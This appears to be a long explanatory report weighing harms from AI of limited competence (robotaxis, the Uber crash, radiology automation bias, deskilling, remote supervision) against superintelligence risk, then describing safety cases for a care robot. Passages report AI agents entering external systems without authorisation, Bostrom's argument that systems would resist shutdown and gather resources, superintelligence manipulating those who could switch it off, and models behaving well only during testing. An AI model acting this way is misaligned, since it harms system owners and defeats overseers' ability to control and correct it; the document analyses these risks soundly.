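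People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning. When the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo's chief safety officer praised the school district for reducing human violations from more than 10,000 a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo had at least two dozen violations by then. The totals can't be compared directly, but they suggest that an ordinary driver's attention is a low standard for a remote agent, whose only job at that moment was to look at the bus.

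### A test driver who looked down

A supervisor who has to watch continuously faces a harder task than one who answers questions. Attention tends to fall when people watch for something that rarely happens, an effect known as *vigilance decline*. The best-known fatal example involved an early driverless car.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the probable cause was that the safety driver failed to watch the road because her phone distracted her.

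The NTSB examined video of the drive and found that the safety driver looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's software was not designed to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

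The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently. The software was supposed to use the second to check the danger while the safety driver took over, but it didn't alert her when the delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB told the Senate that this had removed a layer of protection.

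An attentive driver would have had a reasonable chance of stopping. At 44 mph, with the road surface that night and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she would have needed to recognise the danger about 2.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which left them very little time even if they were watching. The software could also have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph by braking at its own limit as soon as it recognised the emergency, according to a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

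In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to the NTSB's choice of probable cause. He points out that the car had completed the test route 72 times without incident and argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong for a driver who was looking at a phone, and the NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes. But Green is right that replacing one distracted driver with another person in the same job would leave most of the danger in place. Uber later changed the software to keep the record of an object's movement and to brake as hard as it was allowed to, even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

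### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

A person can also pay close attention and still accept a wrong answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale radiologists use to decide what should happen next.

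The researchers made the suggestions for the first 10 mammograms correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

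These figures exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the AI was simulated. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own.

In a newer experiment, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers look at mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that for the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

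When the tool raised false alarms on healthy women's mammograms, readers were right more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%), perhaps because a low suspicion score on the mark reassured them. On this evidence, a missing warning misleads radiologists more than an unnecessary one. Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less carefully at cancers the tool had missed, with fixations lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. This difference seems too small to explain the whole drop in accuracy on those cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

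This was a pilot study with a test set full of difficult cases. The breast-screening programmes in Sweden and Germany found more cancers with AI support, so a tool's help on most mammograms can outweigh its harm on a few. The harm still matters to an assurance team, because readers are least useful in the cases where the machine fails.

Experience sometimes protects people from following a machine's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without AI. Warnings may help less than one would hope. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*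 describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

Supervisors may also become worse at doing the job without the machine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

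Before the clinics had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopy patients (28.4%). After the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days when they worked without AI. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

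With AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was no better than the doctors had managed before AI arrived, though nearly three points higher than on the days they later worked without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group had likewise become less careful.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in about three months, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a good spell. Doctors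 found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often after AI was introduced as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later study in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

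| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse once it was withdrawn. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranged from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. That is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the 31% lower odds in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths. The effect on the inexperienced doctors is harder to judge, because they were gaining experience throughout and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

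The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, but they might look less carefully on a day without AI if they have got used to its help. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, doctors would keep their skills, but they might still miss more adenomas when a hospital's AI fails for an afternoon.

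### People who supervise robots from far away

Remote supervisors have all these problems and must also work through a network connection. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 driverless taxis, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half the agents work in the Philippines.

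Signals between Waymo's cars and its remote agents have a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, which summarises the company's letter to Markey. At 30 mph, a car travels nearly 7 metres in the half second a signal takes to go to the Philippines and back. The delay hardly matters when an agent is advising a stationary car. Waymo's agents do not drive, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Axios found that delays differ between companies, each of which decides for itself how much delay is safe.

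A care robot has less room for delay. Suppose a robot is steadying a woman on her way to the bathroom while an operator abroad watches, and she trips. The video takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the operator needs at least half a second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. By then she may be on the floor. A distant operator can decide whether she should walk to the bathroom, or call someone to help her up, but software in the robot or a person in the room has to catch her.

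The number of robots one person can supervise depends on the kind of help the person gives. An operator can steer only one robot's arms at a time. If 10,000 home robots each needed an hour of this a day, spread evenly over ten hours, the maker would need 1,000 operators working throughout. Giving occasional advice takes far fewer people, but each knows less about any particular home. Someone supervising 43 robots cannot remember that Mrs Jones always sits down halfway along the corridor and that this is not a fall.

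Privacy makes the problem harder, because protecting it can keep an operator from seeing a hazard. A driverless taxi films the street, whereas a care robot may film someone bathing or using the toilet. 1X requires the owner's permission for each session with NEO, which is a sensible protection but leaves no operator watching when something goes wrong between sessions. Blurring the picture would protect a resident's modesty but might also hide the hand that the gripper is about to close on. Consent is also difficult, because a resident with dementia may not understand that a stranger is watching, and a visiting grandchild has not agreed to be filmed.

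### Designs that help

A promising design has people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Working alone, Chen's readers found 71% of the cancers the tool missed, so a system that kept those first judgements would preserve many of the detections lost with AI support. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists looked at the images before they saw the program's marks, though the trial did not test whether this order made the difference. Recording a judgement first doesn't remove automation bias altogether. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital could require a second reader whenever someone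 withdraws a finding because the AI disagrees, but this would take up time, which is usually what hospitals buy AI to save.

Selective referral, in which the machine sends people only the cases that need human review, has better evidence. The Swedish trial reserved a second reader for high-risk examinations, which nearly halved the reading workload without a large increase in missed cancers, though at least one radiologist still read every examination. If a system refers only the cases it rates as uncertain, people never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The Uber car, for example, did not detect that it had misjudged the pedestrian until the last moment. Referral may also change how people judge cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their standard when their list contains more cancers than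 usual.

Better alerts would help too, but reducing their number is not enough. Chen's readers took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none, so extra marks take up time. Her team wants tools that miss fewer cancers without adding marks. That requires a more accurate model, because lowering the threshold catches more cancers only by raising more false alarms. Uber's mistake was to deal with false alarms by withholding the driver's warning as well as the braking. The warning could have sounded a second earlier without making the car brake unnecessarily. Dratsch has suggested that systems show how confident they are, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but this helps only if the confidence is lower when the system is wrong.

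The case for limiting operators' workload rests more on arithmetic than on trials. Suppose that each robot in a care home needs help once an hour on average, that a request takes about a minute, and that one operator answers them all. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait before the operator responds, where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy:

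average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × 1 minute

| Robots per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 45 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |

A nine-minute wait for an operator with 54 robots is far too long for a resident hanging in a sling. A manager might miss this problem because the operator still has six free minutes an hour. Several operators sharing one queue would answer faster, and urgent requests could go to the front. The home would still need someone on the ward who could reach the resident and lower her by hand.

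## Limited competence or superintelligence: which danger presses more

When Winfield told HARDtalk that artificial stupidity was a bigger danger than superintelligence, he was making a comparison. No number of failing cars, care robots or diagnostic models can settle it without some view of superintelligence as well. The case for his ranking combines four claims:

- Incompetent AI systems are already harming people.
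- People credit narrow systems with general ability, and so rely on them where they fail.
- Superintelligence is remote or impossible.
- Attention is scarce, so worrying about superintelligence takes it away from present harms.

The claim about present harm could be true even if the other three were false, but the ranking needs more than that.

### Harm that is already happening

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, studied 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI failure had caused harm. They selected these from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile. The harm goes well beyond cars and hospitals. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, whom it accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

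Some of the products were built to do something impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down after release, or never had the abilities their makers claimed. Raji and colleagues complain that policy debates overlook these failures, and that officials ask whether a system is fair or explainable before anyone has established that it works.

Though a collection of reported failures can't show how often AI fails, because nobody counted the uses that went well, it is enough to show that the harm is real. Russell would have gone bankrupt however far away superintelligence was. But Raji and colleagues also call the fear of losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature", since AI must work at all before it can work too well. That argument is much weaker, because the failure of a benefits program in the 2010s is little evidence of what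 a different kind of system can do in 2026, and companies can sell useless products and very capable ones at the same time.

### Too much credit for narrow machines

Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the trouble starts when people assume that a machine that can beat everyone at Go is clever in other ways, as a person with that skill probably would be. He points out that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, could not even move the pieces. People who overlook such limits may use a diagnostic system on a disease it doesn't cover.

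The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms are evidence for Bundy's view, at least in part. The Kenyan clinicians made the opposite mistake when they left much of AI Consult's good advice unused. People both overestimate and underestimate what these systems can do. Bundy's remedy is a machine that recognises its own limits and warns its users. This would help with both mistakes, but a chatbot that is highly confident in nearly every answer can't yet do it.

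Bundy concludes that dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity, with an important exception. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed a defence system in which satellites would detect Soviet missiles and lasers would destroy them within seconds, too fast for any person to intervene. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that it would most likely cause a nuclear war by raising a false alarm. A moonrise and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, but people had been there to prevent retaliation.

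Bishop likewise accepts in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that AI could threaten humanity's existence without becoming more intelligent than people. The size of a disaster depends on what people connect a machine to as well as on how intelligent it is, so limited competence isn't always the smaller danger.

### Is superintelligence remote?

In an opening statement at a British Academy debate, printed in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), Winfield called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy", fit perhaps for a conversation in the pub. As evidence, he described a 2009 phone call from a journalist about a meeting on robot ethics. They agreed that it was a dull story, but the newspaper ran it under the headline "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots". The anecdote shows how a newspaper exaggerated the danger of robots, but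 it has no bearing on how far off superintelligence is.

Bundy accepts that general AI is possible in principle, but thinks that predictions of a sudden leap treat intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, which machines climb until they pass us. In his view, there are many kinds of intelligence, and machines will be brilliant in narrow areas and "incredibly dumb everywhere else". Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, add that a chain reaction of self-improving machines conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms, though they allow that machines that redesign themselves might still make significant jumps.

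Bundy accurately described the AI of 2016, when AlphaGo could only play Go, but his description doesn't fit the general models of 2026. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problems. The same model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. No model had reached 1% when the foundation released the games in March.

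The new models are still very uneven. Astra's score on the games rose to 99.9% when it ran in software with OpenAI's own features for managing its working memory, so its ability depended heavily on the set-up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. In the triage tests, GPT-5.2 handled one asthma case far better than another.

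Bundy also predicted that the areas of dumbness would shrink without disappearing, and so far he has been right. But their boundaries are now harder to see. Nobody would have asked AlphaGo about chest pain, whereas a general model will answer almost any question. Users can infer very little about the quality of its medical advice from its skill at mathematics.

None of this proves that superintelligence is near. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. But a year later, the agents in Kirgis's study were doing the engineering. There is therefore less reason to be confident that superintelligence is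 remote today than Winfield had in 2017.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defend a more careful version of the sceptical view. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate species. They expect AI's effects to depend on how quickly people adopt it, and they think adoption could take decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it, which seems right. Slow adoption would give hospitals and road regulators more time, but it would help less against a system that could do harm from inside the company that built it.

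### Bishop's argument from understanding

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, Bishop (2021) goes further than Bundy, arguing that no computer program can understand anything. Philosophers dispute all three of his arguments.

The best-known argument is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, using a rule book to choose which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer also follows rules about symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it. Bishop answers that Searle could respond correctly to a Chinese joke without finding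 it funny.

The physicist Roger Penrose makes another argument. Let A be a procedure containing every sound method mathematicians have for proving that a computation never stops. A takes the number p of a computation and an input n, and it stops only if it has proved that computation p never stops on n.

1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is itself a computation on one number, so it has its own place in the list of all such computations, say number k.
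2. Now set n to k. A(k, k) is computation k running on k, so A is examining itself.
3. If A stopped, it would have proved that this very computation never stops, which is a contradiction.
4. The computation therefore never stops, and A can never report this.

Penrose argues that human insight must be more than a procedure, because people can see that step 4 is true and A cannot. But step 4 holds only if A is sound. To see that it is true, mathematicians would have to know that their own methods contain no error, and a machine could also work out that *if* A is sound, the computation never stops. Bishop acknowledges the fierce criticism of the argument and quotes the philosopher John Burgess, who observed that logicians can't agree on exactly where the fallacy lies.

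Bishop's own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", concerns consciousness. A program run for a fixed period on known inputs passes through a single sequence of states, which can be paired with the changing states of a rock. If going through those states made a computer conscious, the rock would be conscious too, which Bishop takes to be absurd. The usual objection is that the program, unlike the rock, would have behaved differently with other inputs. Bishop has replied that what would have happened with other inputs can't determine whether a system is conscious.

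Even if all three arguments succeed in showing that a computer can't understand, have insight or feel, they don't show a limit on what it can do. Bishop himself notes that programs have reached superhuman performance at Go, and a cyberattack planned without understanding would do as much damage as one planned with it.

Bishop can infer a lack of danger from a lack of understanding only if a machine without understanding can't carry knowledge from one domain to another. That claim is testable, and the general models of 2026 are evidence against it, since one model now does mathematics and plays unfamiliar games. Driverless cars give it more support. Bishop quotes a source close to Waymo who said in 2018 that "the edge cases are endless", and this still looks true after Waymo's autumn on the freeways.

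### Why some researchers want to start early

The best-known people on the other side are the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning found in much of their work.

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous starts from the fact that people are bad at specifying exactly what they want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Bostrom adds that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, because these help it achieve that goal. If such a system could also improve itself until it far exceeded people at planning and persuasion, they might be unable to correct a mistake in its goal even after discovering it. Hinton left Google in 2023, mainly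 so that he could speak freely about such dangers.

This argument starts with a kind of failure already familiar from systems of limited competence. Dietterich and Horvitz describe a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 mph. They think many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations of this failure. But a superintelligence's failure could be harder to recover from. Waymo could recall its cars after they passed school buses, and aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes. If a superintelligence took control, there might be nobody left to investigate.

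If researchers need twenty years to learn how to control a superintelligence and get only two years' warning, they have to begin while it still seems remote. *Big bang, low bar* takes its title from the principle that the more terrible an outcome is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. This figure is an opinion, not a measurement, but few people would board an aircraft that had a 5% chance of crashing.

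There are good replies to the worry about superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could manipulate the people who could turn it off. That follows if it is better than people at nearly everything, but it can't show that anyone will build such a machine. Intervening when people decide what to build is more promising than relying on an off switch, as researchers on both sides accept.

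Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that early work can be useful. In a passage quoted in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, they say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The electricity comparison is a good argument against detailed laws for machines that don't exist, but it gives little reason to avoid studying warning signs in existing machines. Even Dietterich and Horvitz, who thought loss of control was unlikely and far off, wanted researchers to investigate it.

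### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, AI agents accessed external computer systems without authorisation, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged. These incidents do not clearly settle whether limited competence or superintelligence is the more pressing danger.

A less capable agent would have failed to break into a well-run computer system, so in that sense the agents were too competent for the controls around them. But a security tester's job includes knowing which systems are off limits, and an agent that can't tell lacks part of the competence its task requires. It resembles a driverless car that handles traffic well but then drives into a closed lane.

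If an agent knew that a system was off limits and went in anyway to serve its goal, limited competence does not explain what it did. More competence would then only make it more dangerous, which is what Russell and Bostrom fear. The household robot tests in *SayDo* showed that knowledge alone may not prevent harm. Both explanations probably apply. An agent that is excellent at getting into systems but poor at judging whether it should is worse than one that is bad at both.

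The people who build these systems have limited competence too. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post, describes a mistake at OpenAI that reversed the reward signal during a model's training. The model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could, and nobody noticed until training had finished, because the team was asleep. The post argues that a moderately capable AI could cause a catastrophe if people responded badly enough. One commenter replied that a disaster large enough to kill everyone seems much less likely without superintelligence. The objection is fair, but a disaster could kill far fewer people and still be a catastrophe.

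### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Bundy says that worrying about smart machines distracts people from dumb ones. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru regards warnings of extinction as a diversion by some of the people who invest heavily in AI. A 2023 *Nature* editorial said that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed each participant five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how serious they would be.

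If existential warnings distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses lower than the control group does:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
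| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, and some would appear to be supported just by chance. Only the impact rating in May moved in the direction critics feared, and it did not do so again in June's larger sample. The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

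This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, but it comes from members of the public who read a few headlines once. It can't show how years of such headlines affect research budgets or how ministers spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same reservation about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that concern about existential risk has distracted governments from more immediate harms. California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove just as disruptive. The evidence is limited to a few American examples up to 2024, and one of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on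 existential risk. Brookings, which wants most of the attention to go to urgent harms, discloses that Meta is a donor. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs, since an hour spent removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Existential warnings may not even attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

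Much of the work on one danger also applies to the other. Dietterich and Horvitz propose software that continually checks a system's behaviour against its designers' intentions and steps in when the two diverge. This would help with both a confused home robot and an agent that exceeds its authority. Brookings puts present harms first but thinks research on today's misaligned models may offer clues to the more distant problem of superintelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from present AI could make other existential risks worse.

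The two dangers overlap only in part. Researchers can estimate a sepsis model's error rate by counting its mistakes, but they can't estimate the risk of extinction that way. Methods designed for ordinary errors would also fail on a system that behaves well only during testing.

### How the ranking depends on who is asking

Someone with money to spend needs to know how much good the next million pounds would do. A rough estimate is

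lives saved = probability of the harm × deaths if it happens × share of the danger the work removes.

The last term reflects how tractable and how neglected a problem is. It is close to zero if nobody knows what to do, and it shrinks once many others are doing the obvious things.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI errors of limited competence will certainly kill 200,000 people worldwide over twenty years, and that £10 million of better testing would prevent 0.1% of those deaths. The same money spent on controlling superintelligence would remove only 0.001% of a risk to eight billion people:

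| | Limited competence | Superintelligence at 1 in 1,000 | Superintelligence at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 200,000 | 8 million | 400 million |
| Share of the danger removed | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Expected lives saved | 200 | 80 | 4,000 |

The ranking reverses at a probability of one in 400. Nobody can tell whether the true probability is above or below that, or whether the work would remove 0.001% of the danger or none of it. This uncertainty is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who is certain of the ranking, and a reason not to let the multiplication decide everything. A large enough disaster will outweigh any present harm, even if its probability is poorly estimated.

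A hospital can do almost nothing about superintelligence, but it can find out in a few weeks whether a sepsis model works on its own patients. Limited competence is therefore the more pressing danger there, even if the hospital's managers agree with Hinton about superintelligence.

Which danger a regulator should put first depends on its powers. A road safety agency should worry about how driverless cars handle school buses and closed lanes, because it can act on those problems. A regulator responsible for general models can't separate the two dangers as easily, since the same model may give poor medical advice and also break into someone else's computer. Requiring companies to report both kinds of incident would cost little more than requiring them to report one.

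Research funders have the most freedom to choose between the two dangers, and the hardest choice. Recalls, lawsuits and bad publicity already push carmakers to correct their errors, so a funder may do more good by supporting slow, uncertain work on superintelligence that no customer is asking for. A funder who thinks the chance of catastrophe is far below one in 400 could reasonably prefer hospital trials.

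A funder who can't decide between the two dangers could pay for resilience, which means helping hospitals, power grids and other services to keep working when an AI system fails or attacks them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach to catastrophic risks. Jackson (2026) recommends it in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* because damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life. Resilience would do little against a true superintelligence, but a hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better protected from both a faulty update and a hostile agent.

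## Building a safety case before release

A company that wants to sell a robot for steadying frail people has to show that the robot is safe enough before many people have used it. Engineers usually do this by writing a safety case, which sets out the argument and the evidence for it.

The obvious alternative is to test the robot until everyone is satisfied. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why this fails for dangers that have to be very rare. Suppose that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and that nobody knows anything else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is

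(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1), or about one half.

A catastrophic failure of an airliner should happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. Even if no catastrophic failure occurred in that time, there would be only an even chance of getting through the next billion hours without one.

Regulators can approve airliners because engineers also understand how they work. If that understanding makes the engineers 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, then after *n* hours without a failure they can expect about 10*n* more. Even on the least favourable assumption about the other 5%, the chance of no failure in those further hours is about 96%. A maker who needs confidence in the first 100,000 hours of use would need 10,000 failure-free hours of testing, which ten robots could complete in six weeks. Experience from the first year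 would support a larger fleet in the second.

Engineers have much less reason to be 95% confident in a neural network, because nobody can fully read the rule it has learned. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore doubt that this shortcut can be used for learned software, so the maker has to get confidence from another source.

### From the intended use to the argument

Researchers at the University of York have written two guides to building a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers its machine-learned parts. The table applies the general procedure to an invented steadying robot.

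| Step | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| State the use and operational design domain | The robot steadies residents who can stand, on dry indoor floors |
| Find the hazards | A resident loses her balance and the robot does not support her |
| Set a tolerable rate | At most one serious injury a year across all the robots |
| Assign requirements to parts | The vision model misses at most 1 in 1,000 losses of balance, and so does a separate force monitor |
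| Gather evidence | Tests of both parts with people of different heights, weights and gaits |
| Argue from the evidence to the claim | Both parts meet their requirements, so injuries will stay below the target |
| Look for what would defeat the argument | A situation in which both parts fail together |

The description of the design domain has to include any difference that matters for safety. The SACE guide gives the example of an office robot whose makers list "walls" among the things it will encounter, though its lidar may not detect glass ones. Listing "people" for a shuttle bus would also hide the difference between adults and children. The maker of the steadying robot might have to list slippers, socks and bare feet separately, because they grip the floor differently.

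To find hazards with SACE, the maker goes through each task and examines every point where the robot has to choose what to do. At each point, the maker compares the real situation with the software's interpretation of it and considers every action the robot could take.

| Resident | Software's conclusion | Robot's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing her balance | Losing her balance | Supports her | Safe, if the force is right |
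| Losing her balance | Losing her balance | Stops and lets go | She may fall |
| Losing her balance | Steady | Keeps a light hold | She may fall |
| Steady | Losing her balance | Grips her suddenly | It may bruise her or pull her over |
| Steady | Steady | Keeps a light hold | Safe |

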